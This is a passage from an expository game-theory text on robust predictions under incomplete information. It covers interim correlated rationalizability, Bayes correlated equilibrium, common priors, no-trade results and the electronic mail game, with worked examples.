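Brandenburger and Dekel state the theorem in terms of payoffs, which makes the players' disagreement easy to see. In matching pennies where the loser pays the winner 1, a player who thinks the opponent shows Heads with probability q can expect to earn |2q − 1|, which lies between 0 and 1. By the theorem, every pair of expected payoffs in this range occurs in some a posteriori equilibrium after some pair of signals, including 1 for both players. The actual payoffs always add up to zero, so players who both expect to win can't both be right.

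### Is equilibrium an assumption or a notation?

Economists interpret theorems of this kind in two ways. Under the informational interpretation, the players really do observe signals and play an equilibrium, but the analyst doesn't know what the signals are. Equilibrium is then a substantive assumption, and the theorem shows that it doesn't help the analyst rule anything out. Bergemann and Morris remark that even with this strong and "perhaps unjustified" assumption, all rationalizable play remains possible if players may see signals unrelated to payoffs.

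On the epistemic reading, the analyst assumes only common belief in rationality, and equilibrium is a convenient way to write this down. Brandenburger and Dekel read their result this way and conclude that common knowledge of rationality alone implies equilibrium behaviour. A "signal" is then a label for a state of mind, which consists of an action and a belief that makes the action optimal. If every type in the model takes a best reply, and players give probability only to types in the model, then every player is certain that the others are rational, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on.

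The requirement that players be right about each other's strategies then adds almost no restriction. The players in the constructed equilibrium all agree that the type labeled Launch launches, but only because the analyst named the type after its action. They can still disagree about how likely that type is.

Tan and Werlang (1988), in *The Bayesian Foundations of Solution Concepts of Games*, use neither signals nor equilibrium. They describe a player by a belief about the others' actions, a belief about the others' beliefs about actions, and so on. They prove the equivalence between rationalizability and common belief in rationality level by level. A rational player who believes in the others' rationality up to level k takes an action that survives k + 1 rounds of deletion.

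Their theorems cover games with known payoffs, but the levels can be counted the same way when the state is uncertain. In the launch game with an unknown market, nothing is eliminated after the second round, so the analyst's predictions don't require equilibrium or the higher levels of common belief.

### Common belief in rationality when payoffs are uncertain

Dekel and colleagues prove the epistemic result for a given information structure. They place the structure inside a larger model that also describes what players do and what they expect others to do. Each player has a set of epistemic types, each consisting of one of the player's original types, an action, and a belief about the state and the other players' epistemic types. Dekel and colleagues then impose two conditions.

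- **Rationality.** Each player's action is a best reply given the player's belief.
- **Agreement with the information structure.** Each player gives the states and the others' original types the probabilities that the structure assigns to the player's own original type.

Their Proposition 2 shows that if both conditions hold and are common certainty, every player takes an ICR action for their original type. Conversely, there is an epistemic model in which both conditions are common certainty and every ICR action of every original type occurs.

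To prove the first half, we collect the actions of all epistemic types who are certain that the two conditions are common certainty. Each such type gives probability only to others who are also certain of this, so the part of its belief about states, original types and actions is a conjecture over collected actions. The agreement condition gives this conjecture the probabilities that ICR requires, and rationality makes the type's action a best reply to it. Therefore, no round of deletion can remove a collected action.

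The second half reuses the construction in which actions serve as signals, but each pair (tᵢ, aᵢ) is now an epistemic type. Both conditions hold for every type in this model, so they are common certainty.

In the betting game at p = 1/2, b and n can now be epistemic types instead of signals. Each player has a single original type. Player 1 bets because she believes that if the state is θ, player 2 is the kind of person who bets, and if it is θ′, the kind who doesn't. She may believe this even if neither player has observed anything.

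An analyst who doesn't know the information structure can drop the agreement condition. The same two steps then show that common belief in rationality allows exactly the ex post rationalizable actions, which are the actions in the union formula.

#### The referee's reading

A referee suggested to Dekel and colleagues that their result could equally be a foundation for IIR, the version in which a player can't expect an opponent of a given type to act differently in different states. An epistemic type takes the same action in every state, so every player in this model who is rational, and certain that the others are, takes an action that is IIR for their *epistemic* type.

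Dekel and colleagues accept the observation but ask what the players can do in the original game, as Aumann did in 1987 when he placed a game with known payoffs inside a larger space with a common prior. In the betting game, Bet is IIR for epistemic type b but not for the single original type. An analyst whose data describe only the original types can't tell b from n, so ICR is more useful. If the analyst takes the union over all structures, the choice between IIR and ICR makes no difference.

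#### Adding independence

IIR for the original types requires a further assumption. Dekel and colleagues prove that IIR corresponds to common certainty of rationality, of the information structure, and of independent beliefs. Beliefs are independent if a player who knew another player's original type would learn nothing further about that player's action from the state or from anyone else's choice.

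Brandenburger and Dekel have a similar result for known payoffs, and they give a three-player example of how much independence can matter. Player 1 chooses U or D, and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 3 can guess player 1's choice, U or D, or bet that the other two match, which means choosing U with L or D with R. A correct guess earns player 3 a payoff of 1, and a correct bet earns 0.7. If player 3 bets on a match, players 1 and 2 get 2 each when they match and nothing otherwise. If player 3 guesses, player 1 gets 1 for U and nothing for D, and player 2 gets 1 for L and nothing for R.

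If player 3 thinks that "U with L" and "D with R" each have probability 1/2, betting on a match earns 0.7 and guessing U or D earns 0.5. The bet is then rationalizable, and so is every other action. But if player 3 treats the two choices as independent, a match is never more likely than the more likely of U and D, so one of the guesses always beats the bet. Once the bet is ruled out, player 1 chooses U, player 2 chooses L and player 3 guesses U.

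### Why Bergemann and Morris keep to the informational reading

The epistemic reading needs weaker assumptions about behaviour, but Bergemann and Morris avoid it. In applications such as auctions, they ask what bidders might do if the bidders know more than the analyst has recorded. They also want to set aside three difficulties that arise only if types represent states of mind.

An expansion includes each player's beliefs about how their own signal arises, and so about what they would have believed after a different one. This makes sense if the signal is a market study that the firm hasn't read yet. It is harder to interpret if the signal is the player's own state of mind, since players are never in a position to wonder which state of mind they will turn out to have.

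A second difficulty is that the analyst may not be able to state an assumption in terms of things that players have beliefs about. Battigalli and colleagues call an assumption expressible if it concerns only actions, payoff states and the players' information, beliefs about these, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. An assumption about the types in a particular type space may not be expressible, because two types can differ in name without differing in anything expressible. The problem doesn't arise on the informational reading, since two types with the same beliefs about payoffs may have seen different coin tosses. The kind of independence IIR requires can also be expressible, but the analyst has to list the payoff-irrelevant information that players might condition on.

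The remaining difficulty is what a common prior means for players who have always known their own types.

Forges and Ray trace the informational approach back to Aumann's 1974 paper, which used a single space for all states of the world. That space can include both facts about payoffs and events that don't affect them, such as horse races. Forges and Ray consider the distinction between these two kinds of information fragile, and think Bergemann and Morris gave it up.

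### Would experience lead to a common prior?

Assuming equilibrium opens the informational reading to an objection. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to play Bayesian games*, assume that people reach equilibrium by playing a game many times and seeing what happens. Experience that teaches players how the others behave will usually also teach them how often each state occurs. It is then odd to assume, as the union formula allows, that players are right about each other's strategies but disagree about the probabilities of the states.

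They test this with self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player plays a best reply to their beliefs about nature and the others' strategies, and those beliefs correctly predict whatever the player sees. The beliefs may still be wrong about things the player never sees.

In one of their examples, nature picks L or R with equal probability. A column player sees the choice and earns 1 for naming it correctly. Two row players see nothing. Each can play U, which always earns 3/4, or D, which earns 1 if the column player names a particular side and 0 otherwise. The side is L for the first row player and R for the second. Suppose the first thinks L has probability 0.9 and the second thinks R does. In equilibrium, both know that the column player names the side correctly, so both expect 0.9 from D and play it. But if they play repeatedly and see what the column player names, both learn that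 each side comes up half the time. They then expect only 1/2 from D and switch to U.

Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine prove that self-confirming equilibria have the same strategies as the Nash equilibria with the correct prior if players see the others' actions and each player's payoff depends only on the actions and that player's own type. The same is true if players see their own payoffs and these differ for every combination of actions and types. Players can keep disagreeing when play doesn't test their beliefs. In another of their examples, two players are certain of different states, and each has an action that is better, given their belief, whatever the other does. These two actions give both players a payoff of zero in either state, so neither ever sees anything that contradicts their belief.

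In the betting game, the objection is decisive if the players bet repeatedly. Player 1 is certain that both get b only in θ, and player 2 is certain that both get b only in θ′. The first time both bet, one of them loses 4, an outcome that player had thought impossible.

The equality of the two unions answers part of the objection. Common belief in rationality already allows betting, so players don't need to have learned each other's strategies. An analyst who finds equilibrium without a common prior implausible can drop equilibrium and keep the same set of actions. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine also object that equilibrium treats nature differently from the players, because it requires agreement about strategies but not about states. Common belief in rationality doesn't require agreement about either. They allow that equilibrium without a common prior may make sense if players reach it by deliberation,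 but they doubt that players could do the calculations or choose among several equilibria. Players who only have common belief in rationality don't have to find an equilibrium.

The equality doesn't imply that these actions will last once players have experience. If the same people play often and see the results, the set can be much too wide. If they see very little, it can even be too narrow, because learning from experience doesn't involve reasoning about whether the others are rational. A supplier who never finds out what the firm did, or what its own choice earned, could keep believing that the firm drops the product and keep refusing to stock parts, an action the union formula rules out.

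How much the objection matters therefore depends on the game. It does not undermine the analyst's lists in the launch game, because Launch, Pilot and Stock all occur in an equilibrium where the firm sees the market and both players agree on the odds. If those odds are correct, experience gives neither player a reason to change.

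## What changes if all players must share one prior?

The unions so far include information structures in which the players' beliefs contradict each other. In the betting game, for example, no single prior produces both players' beliefs about signals b and n. An analyst may want to exclude such structures by requiring a common prior.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the common prior assumption. He accepts that people with different information may hold different probabilities, but sees no rational basis for disagreement between people who have always had the same information. He adds that the theory rules out very little without a common prior. This last point makes the assumption convenient but gives no reason to believe it, and it doesn't answer Battigalli's objection that many games have no moment before the players learn their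 types.

A common prior also lets the analyst use the players' shared probabilities to ask how often something happens as well as whether it can happen. The answer becomes a set of probability distributions over states and combinations of actions. These distributions forecast real frequencies only if the shared prior matches the actual odds, as it does in poker.

### Aumann's theorem for known payoffs

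Suppose a mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if every player is willing to follow their own recommendation without seeing the others'.

In matching pennies, let HT be the probability under the common prior that the matching player shows Heads and the other shows Tails, and define HH, TH and TT similarly. A matching player told to show Heads will do so only if HH ≥ HT, and one told to show Tails only if TT ≥ TH. The opponent wants the sides to differ, so HT ≥ TT and TH ≥ HH must also hold. Therefore HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH, so all four probabilities are 1/4 and both players have an expected payoff of zero. Without a common prior, both could expect to win every time.

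Aumann describes a game by a set of "states of the world", each of which specifies what every player knows and does. All players share one prior over these states. He proves that if every player maximizes expected payoff given their information in every state, the resulting distribution over action combinations is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium arises this way, because each player's information can be the action recommended to them.

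He uses a game in which Column pays Row the following amounts to illustrate what the common prior contributes.

| Row's action | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

Every action is rationalizable. With different priors, both players can expect to win 3. Suppose Row chooses Middle or Bottom, and Column chooses Middle or Right. Row believes Row's payoff will be 9 with probability 2/3, and Column believes it will be −9 with probability 2/3. Each expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, while the safe action, Top for Row and Left for Column, would earn 2.

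With a common prior, only Top and Left remain. Top guarantees Row at least 1, so Column must lose at least 1 on average. If Row ever chose anything but Top, Column could lose less than 1 on average by always choosing Left. So Row always chooses Top, and Column's best reply is Left.

### Bayes correlated equilibrium

Bergemann and Morris extend this idea to uncertain payoffs. The analyst starts from an information structure with a common prior π(t, θ) over types and states, which describes what the players know at least. If the analyst isn't sure that they know anything, each player has a single type and π is just a prior over the states. The mediator now knows the state and everyone's type, and recommends the action combination a with probability σ(a | t, θ). The function σ is a decision rule. It is obedient if, for every player i, type tᵢ, recommended action aᵢ and alternative a′ᵢ,

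Σ π(t, θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ) · uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) ≥ Σ π(t, θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ) · uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ),

where both sums run over the states θ, the others' types t₋ᵢ and the others' actions a₋ᵢ. An obedient decision rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, or BCE. (The formula printed in Bergemann and Morris's 2017 article leaves θ out of π. *Incomplete Information Robustness* has the full version.)

Each side of the inequality is an expected payoff multiplied by the probability that player i has type tᵢ and hears aᵢ. Dividing by that probability gives the usual condition for a best reply. If the probability is zero, the inequality reduces to 0 ≥ 0.

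Bergemann and Morris admit that it looks contrived to assume the mediator knows a state that no player knows, but this assumption lets the concept cover every possible outcome. The mediator represents all the signals that players might receive, and signals such as market studies depend on the state. Makris and Renou (2021) stress in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* that the mediator is only a metaphor.

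### The equivalence theorem

An expansion has a common prior if all players agree on the probabilities φ(s | t, θ) of the extra signals. Bergemann and Morris show that a decision rule is a BCE exactly when some common-prior expansion has an equilibrium that produces it. The proof follows Morris's proof for games with known payoffs. Since σ now denotes the decision rule, β denotes the players' strategies.

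A BCE σ can be turned into a Bayes-Nash equilibrium by giving each player one signal for each action and setting φ = σ, so that players receive their recommendations as signals. Because σ satisfies obedience, following the signal is optimal for player i if the others follow theirs. Everyone following their signals is therefore an equilibrium, and it produces σ.

**From an equilibrium to a BCE.** Take any common-prior expansion and any equilibrium β of the expanded game. It produces the decision rule

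σ(a | t, θ) = Σ φ(s | t, θ), summed over the signals s at which β(t, s) = a.

Suppose that type tᵢ plays aᵢ after signal sᵢ. Because β is an equilibrium, for every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ π(t, θ) · φ(s | t, θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), θ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, β₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the state and the others' types and signals. Add up these inequalities for all the signals after which tᵢ plays aᵢ, and collect the terms in which the others play the same a₋ᵢ. The result is the obedience inequality for aᵢ. In words, an action that is best after each of several signals is also best for a player who knows only that one of them arrived.

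The common prior matters in this last step because the same φ appears in every player's inequalities, so one decision rule satisfies them all. If each player had a different φᵢ, the sums would produce a different rule for each player.

The theorem holds for games in which everyone moves once. Makris and Renou extend it to games with several stages, where the mediator must make recommendations at every point in the game. In their opening example, player 2 moves after player 1 without seeing player 1's choice. If we list each player's complete plans in a table and find its BCE, we get only one outcome, which gives each player a payoff of 1. But if player 2 learns what player 1 did, there is an equilibrium that gives each of them a payoff of 2. The table method leaves this equilibrium out because it doesn't account for extra signals that reveal earlier moves.

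### Why the bounds are easy to compute

The obedience inequalities are linear in the products π(t, θ) · σ(a | t, θ), which form a joint distribution over states, types and actions. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) defines a BCE directly as such a distribution that satisfies obedience and gives states and types their original probabilities. The probability of an event and a player's average payoff are also linear in this distribution, so the analyst can find their highest and lowest possible values with a linear program, even though the BCE cover infinitely many information structures. The conditions for an ordinary equilibrium with randomization, by contrast, multiply one unknown probability by another.

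Any mixture of two BCE is also a BCE, because it satisfies the same inequalities. So if the analyst finds the highest and lowest probability of an event, every probability in between is possible as well.

### How often can the firm launch?

In the launch game, suppose the common prior gives each market probability 1/2 and the analyst doesn't know whether the players have any further information. The linear program has 12 unknowns, one for each combination of a state and a pair of actions. It has eight obedience inequalities, six for the firm and two for the supplier, and two equations that fix the probability of each state.

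Most of the unknowns turn out to be zero, because the firm never obeys a recommendation to drop the product and the supplier therefore never obeys one to refuse. That leaves two unknowns, the probability x of a launch in a good market and the probability y of a launch in a bad market. The firm follows a recommendation to launch if

1/2 · 3x + 1/2 · 0y ≥ 1/2 · 2x + 1/2 · 2y, or x ≥ 2y.

It follows a recommendation to pilot if 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − y) ≥ 3(1 − x). This simplifies to x ≥ 2y − 1, which is true whenever x ≥ 2y.

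The overall probability of a launch is (x + y)/2. Since x is at most 1 and y is at most x/2, the maximum is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4. The minimum is 0, when x = y = 0, and every value in between is possible.

To launch with probability 3/4, the firm must always hear "launch" in a good market and hear it half the time in a bad one. After "launch", a good market has probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, which makes the firm indifferent. The firm can't launch more often than this, because it launches only if it gives a good market probability at least 2/3. If it launched more than 3/4 of the time, its average probability of a good market would exceed 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, but that average must equal the prior, which is 1/2.

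The bounds depend on the prior, but the list of possible actions does not. A firm that initially believes the market is good with probability 0.01 launches at most 1.5% of the time. If that probability is 0.9, the firm launches at least 70% of the time.

Some predictions hold whatever the prior is. At least two thirds of launches must take place in good markets, because the firm launches only when it believes a good market has probability at least 2/3. The firm's average payoff must be at least 2, because it could always pilot. In the earlier sections the firm only expected to earn at least 2, but now it does so on average, as long as the prior matches the actual odds.

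#### What more information does to the bounds

Now suppose the analyst knows that the firm has read a report that is right 80% of the time in either market. The two markets are still equally likely at the start. After a favourable report, the firm believes the market is good with probability 0.8. Further signals can lead it to pilot, but only if they raise its probability of a bad market to at least 1/3, so it pilots at most 0.2/(1/3) = 60% of the time. After an unfavourable report, it launches at most 0.2/(2/3) = 30% of the time. Since the two reports are equally likely, the overall probability of a launch lies between 0.2 and 0.65.

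| What the firm knows at least | Lowest probability of a launch | Highest probability of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.75 |
| A report that is right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.75 |
| A report that is right 80% of the time | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| The market | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Information the firm already has can only narrow the range, because the mediator can add to what the firm knows but can't take anything away. The 60% report has no effect on the range because neither result would persuade the firm to launch on its own. Bergemann and Morris generalize this to many players. They define when one information structure contains more information than another, and prove that more information in this sense can only shrink the set of BCE in any game.

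#### Choosing the signals

A consultant who earns a commission on each launch would design the market study to make the launch probability 3/4. Bergemann and Morris (2016) study such problems in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*. In their example, a bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who stays gains y if the bank is solvent, where y is between 0 and 1, and loses 1 if it is insolvent. Running earns zero. A regulator who wants to prevent a run can design a stress test. Always staying would lose the depositor money on average, so the regulator can't prevent every run. By the obedience inequalities, the depositor must run from an insolvent bank with probability at least 1 − y. The best test passes every solvent bank and fails an insolvent one with exactly that probability, which is one in ten when y = 0.9.

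### Why nobody bets

In the betting game, a common prior rules out betting. The players' payoffs add up to −2 when both bet and −1 when only one bets, because that player loses the fee. When neither bets, both get zero.

Take any BCE, for any common prior and any initial types. A player who hears "bet" could choose Not and get zero, so obedience requires the expected payoff from betting to be at least zero. Not always earns zero, so each player's overall expected payoff is at least zero too, and so is the sum of the two. But the sum is also

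−2 × (probability that both bet) − 1 × (probability that exactly one bets).

This is at least zero only if both probabilities are zero, so nobody ever bets.

The argument needs a common prior because it adds the two players' expected gains. With signals b and n, player 1 gave b probability 1/2 and expected to gain 0.5 after it, for an overall expected gain of 0.25. Player 2 expected the same. These expected gains add up to 0.5, even though the actual payoffs never add up to more than zero, because the players used different probabilities.

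There is no trade in any BCE of a trading game if trade never creates a joint gain after fees, as in the betting game. Bergemann and Morris (2017) state this result for all their trading games, in which each state favours exactly one player. They rely on earlier no-trade theorems, but their definition of a trading game is too broad for the result. Suppose the favoured player gains 10 and the other loses only 1, the states are equally likely, and the fee is tiny. Two players who know nothing about the state would both accept the trade, since each expects to gain about 4.5.

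### Signals that reveal nothing about the state

The analyst may be sure of the players' belief hierarchies but not of which coin tosses or rumours they have both observed. In that case only payoff-irrelevant signals should be added. A decision rule is belief-invariant if the probability of each player's own recommendation,

Σ σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ), summed over the others' actions a₋ᵢ,

does not depend on the state or on the others' types. This is the same condition that makes an expansion payoff-irrelevant. An obedient, belief-invariant decision rule is a belief-invariant BCE.

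The equivalence theorem still holds when all players share one prior. A decision rule is a belief-invariant BCE exactly when some payoff-irrelevant expansion with a common prior has an equilibrium that produces it. The proof is the same, except that it must also show that the probability of each action does not depend on the state or the others' types. This follows because an action's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the signals that lead to it, and none of those depends on the state or the others' types.

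In the launch game with nobody informed, belief-invariance requires the firm to hear "launch" equally often in both markets, so x = y. Obedience requires x ≥ 2y, so both are zero and the firm always pilots. The range of launch probabilities from 0 to 3/4 came entirely from signals about the market.

Payoff-irrelevant signals can still make a large difference. In a game due to Liu, which *Incomplete Information Robustness* also uses, two players each choose α or β. In state θ₁ each earns 1 if their actions match, and in θ₂ each earns 1 if they differ. Otherwise they earn nothing. The states are equally likely and neither player knows the state, so without signals each expects to earn 1/2 whatever they do. A mediator who knows the state can raise their expected payoffs well above 1/2.

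- In θ₁, the mediator recommends α to both or β to both, each with probability 1/2.
- In θ₂, the mediator recommends α to one player and β to the other, and each of the two ways of doing this has probability 1/2.

Each player hears α half the time in either state, so the recommendation reveals nothing about the state. Yet both players always earn 1.

Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, trace belief-invariance to Forges, who used it implicitly in 1993. Forges (2006) and Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010) imposed it explicitly. Their concept, the belief-invariant Bayesian solution, also requires the recommendations to depend only on the players' types. Each player in Liu's game has one type, so under that requirement the mediator's recommendations could not vary with the state, and the players could not expect more than 1/2. The version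 here drops the requirement, for the same reason that ICR lets a player expect the others' actions to vary with the state.

Liu defined this version in 2015 under another name. His decomposition of structures with redundant types lets the analyst either include the correlation in the information structure and look for Bayes-Nash equilibria, or leave it out and look for belief-invariant BCE. Both methods give the same outcomes. Bergemann and colleagues leave it out, so that a type is only a belief hierarchy.

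### Four solution concepts

The analyst chooses separately whether the players share a prior and which extra signals they may receive. Bergemann and Morris arrange the resulting concepts in a table.

| | Payoff-irrelevant signals only | Any extra signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Priors may differ** | ICR | Belief-free rationalizability |
| **Common prior** | Belief-invariant BCE | BCE |

The top-row concepts give a set of actions for each type, and the bottom-row concepts give a set of decision rules. If a type takes an action with positive probability in a BCE, the action is belief-free rationalizable for that type. If the BCE is belief-invariant, the action is also ICR. When everyone knows the payoffs, the two columns are the same, and the bottom row becomes Aumann's correlated equilibrium.

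The two examples respond to different choices. In both, each player has one type and each state has probability 1/2.

| Concept | What the firm can do in the launch game | What players can do in the betting game |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-free rationalizability | Launch or Pilot | Bet or Not |
| Interim correlated rationalizability | Pilot | Bet or Not |
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | Launch with any probability up to 3/4, otherwise Pilot | Not |
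| Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium | Pilot | Not |

In the launch game, the possible actions depend on whether the firm may learn about the market, and the common prior only limits how often each one is taken. In the betting game, only the common prior matters, because without it the players can disagree about how the signals arise, even if the signals reveal nothing about the state.

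### Rationalizability under a common prior

Without a common prior, the union of equilibrium actions over all structures equals the union of ICR actions, but with a common prior the two can differ. For example, the betting game with one type per player and p = 1/2 has a common prior, and Bet is ICR there, but no common-prior expansion has an equilibrium in which anyone bets. ICR takes a type's beliefs about states and other types from the prior but leaves its conjecture about their actions free, whereas Aumann's prior also covers the actions.

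An analyst may accept a common prior over states and types without wanting to assume equilibrium. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Direct Representations for Interim Correlated Rationalizability*, study what can happen under ICR across all information structures with a common prior. For BCE, the analyst doesn't need to search over structures, because an outcome can serve as its own information structure. If we draw a state and actions from the BCE and tell each player their action, we get the same distribution back when players follow those actions. To get a similarly compact representation for ICR, Gossner and Veiel replace each type with a record of what the deletion procedure did to it, treat the records as the new types, and run the procedure again. The representation is direct if every type gets back the record it started with.

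#### Why the final set is not enough

Gossner and Veiel use a version of the electronic mail game, which has infinitely many types, to show that the simplest record, the set of actions that a type has left at the end, fails. A structure with four types is enough to see why. Two players each choose Invest or Wait. Each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, except that each loses 1 if both invest in a bad state. Player 1 has types A and C, player 2 has types B and D, and the common prior is as follows.

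| State | Player 1's type | Player 2's type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | A | B | 0.40 |
| Good | C | B | 0.35 |
| Good | C | D | 0.25 |

In a bad state, Wait earns one more than Invest whatever the other player does. In a good state, Invest earns one more if the other invests and one less if the other waits.

1. Type A knows that the state is bad, so it drops Invest. Type B gives a bad state probability 0.40/0.75, which is more than half, so it drops Invest as well.
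2. Type C knows that the state is good, but gives probability 0.35/0.60 to facing type B, who waits. It drops Invest.
3. Type D is certain that it faces type C, so it drops Invest too.

Every type ends with {Wait}. If each player is told only this final set, everyone always hears the same thing and learns nothing, so each player gives the bad state probability 0.4. A player who expects the other to invest then earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average from Invest and nothing from Wait, so Invest survives and the set becomes {Invest, Wait}. This happens because the final sets don't show that the types dropped Invest in different rounds, with each later deletion depending on an earlier one.

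#### Recording the whole sequence

Gossner and Veiel therefore record which actions a type has left after each round of elimination, and call this sequence of sets the type's ICR hierarchy. This works in every game where each player has two actions, including the four-type example. With more actions it can fail, because different types may share a hierarchy, and the new type that replaces them holds the average of their beliefs.

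In their example, player 1 chooses a, b or c, and player 2 chooses x, y or z. Action a earns 1 unless player 2 chooses z, b earns 1 unless player 2 chooses y, and c always earns 2/3. A type of player 1 that is certain player 2 has only x and y left can justify a or b but not c, because a is sure to earn 1. A type that is certain only x and z are left can't justify c either, because b is sure to earn 1. If these two types are merged into one that considers both cases equally likely, the merged type may expect y in the first case and z in the second. Then a and b each earn 1/2 on average, so c is best, and the merged type keeps it even though neither original type could justify it.

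To prevent this, Gossner and Veiel divide the beliefs that lead to the same set of actions into finitely many convex groups, meaning that the average of any two beliefs in a group is also in that group. They add a tag to the record that identifies the group containing the type's belief. Averaging beliefs with the same tag then can't add or remove an action.

Not every round needs a tag. As the procedure continues, the others' sets can only shrink, so a type's own set can only shrink too. If a type's set is the same at the start and end of a stretch of rounds, it is the same throughout, so the analyst has to check only those two rounds.

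This limits the number of conditions. Player i has |Aᵢ| actions and always keeps at least one, so the set can take at most |Aᵢ| different values as it shrinks. Each stretch has one condition at its start, and every stretch except the last, which never ends, has one at its end. One more condition requires the final actions to remain best replies in the limit. With q stretches, the total is q + (q − 1) + 1 = 2q, which is at most 2|Aᵢ|. A type of the firm in the launch game needs at most six nontrivial conditions, and a type in the betting game needs at most four.

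With these tags, a joint distribution over states and ICR hierarchies can arise from a common-prior structure exactly when some distribution over the tagged records satisfies the conditions and gives the original distribution once the tags are removed. There are still infinitely many possible records, because there is no limit on how late a type may drop an action, but the set of records is countable and depends only on the basic game. An analyst who cares only about the final sets can use structures with finitely many types, which Gossner and Veiel prove can approximate every possible distribution of states and final sets as closely as desired.

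Gossner and Veiel's result describes which actions players can justify, but not which of those they take. A distribution over final sets shows how often Invest and Wait are both rationalizable, but not how often players invest. Gossner and Veiel leave predicting actions from these sets for future work.

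## Can a narrower prediction also be robust?

If a procedure leaves several actions, the analyst may want to choose among them. Economists usually do this with a refinement, a rule that keeps only some of the equilibria or rationalizable actions. Suppose two players each choose Attack or Hold, with payoffs that depend on a number θ.

| Player 1's action | Attack | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
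| Hold | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

If it is common knowledge that θ = 0.4, each player earns 0.4 when both attack, and a player who attacks alone loses 0.6. Attacking is a best reply if the other player attacks with probability at least 0.6, so both attacking and both holding are equilibria. One refinement, Pareto dominance, selects the equilibrium that both players prefer, in which both attack. Another, risk dominance, selects the action that in this game is the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to attack or hold. Against such an opponent, attacking earns −0.1 on average, so risk dominance selects Hold.

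Common knowledge of θ is an assumption about infinitely many orders of belief, and an analyst can check only finitely many of them.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed how much the unchecked orders of belief can matter. The numbers here come from Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007).

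The number θ is −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, and each computer then replies to every message it receives. Each message is lost with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player sees only the number of messages their own computer has sent and received.

| θ | Player 1's count | Player 2's count | Probability |
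|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 4 | 1/32 |

The rows continue in the same way, each half as likely as the one before. Deletion now works its way down the table.

1. Player 1 with count 0 knows that θ = −0.4. An attack loses at least 0.4, so player 1 holds.
2. Player 2 with count 0 gives probability 2/3 to θ = −0.4, where player 1 holds. An attack earns at most 2/3 × (−1.4) + 1/3 × 0.4 = −0.8, so player 2 holds.
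3. Player 1 with count 1 knows that θ = 0.4 but gives probability 2/3 to player 2 having count 0 and holding. An attack earns at most 0.4 − 2/3, which is negative, so player 1 holds.
4. At every later count, a player gives probability 2/3 to the other having the lower of the two possible counts, and holds for the same reason.

Every type's only ICR action is therefore Hold. ICR is iterated deletion in which each type's conjecture must match its beliefs about the state and the others' types. Yet a player with count 11 knows that θ = 0.4, knows that the other knows it, and so on through 11 orders. If θ = 0.4 were common knowledge, Attack would also survive deletion.

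Replacing −0.4 with 1.2 reverses the result. Player 1 with count 0 now attacks whatever player 2 does. Player 2 with count 0 earns at least 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.6 from attacking, and every later type earns at least 0.4 − 1/3, which is positive, so everyone attacks. An analyst who has checked 11 orders of belief can't tell which of the two versions the players are playing, or whether θ = 0.4 is common knowledge.

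### The structure theorem

Weinstein and Yildiz generalize this example to all finite games that meet a richness condition. For every player i and action aᵢ, there must be a possible state in which aᵢ is strictly better than any other action whatever the others do. In the attack game, θ = 1.2 makes Attack dominant and θ = −0.4 makes Hold dominant. The launch game fails the condition because Drop is never best in either market. To apply the result, an analyst would have to add states with other payoffs, such as one in which a buyer pays the firm to abandon the product.

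A sequence of types converges to type tᵢ if their beliefs approach those of tᵢ at every order. The orders need not converge at the same speed, so a type far along the sequence can still have high-order beliefs very different from those of tᵢ. The theorem applies to any type tᵢ in a finite information structure and any action aᵢ in ICRᵢ(tᵢ). Under the richness condition, some sequence of types converges to tᵢ, and aᵢ is the only ICR action for each type in the sequence.

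The betting game with p = 1/2 and one type per player illustrates the proof. Both Bet and Not are ICR in this game. To satisfy richness, we add a bonus state and a fine state. Whatever the other player does, Bet earns 1 in the bonus state and −1 in the fine state, while Not earns 0 in both. A player must therefore bet if certain of the bonus state and must not bet if certain of the fine state.

1. Let type B₁ of player 1 give probability 1/2 to "the state is θ and player 2 is certain of the bonus state" and 1/2 to "the state is θ′ and player 2 is certain of the fine state". Player 2 then bets in θ only, so Bet earns player 1 an expected 0.5 and is the only ICR action. Type B₁ of player 2 is the same with θ and θ′ exchanged.
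2. Let type N₁ of either player give θ and θ′ probability 1/2 each and be certain that the other is certain of the fine state. Its only ICR action is Not.
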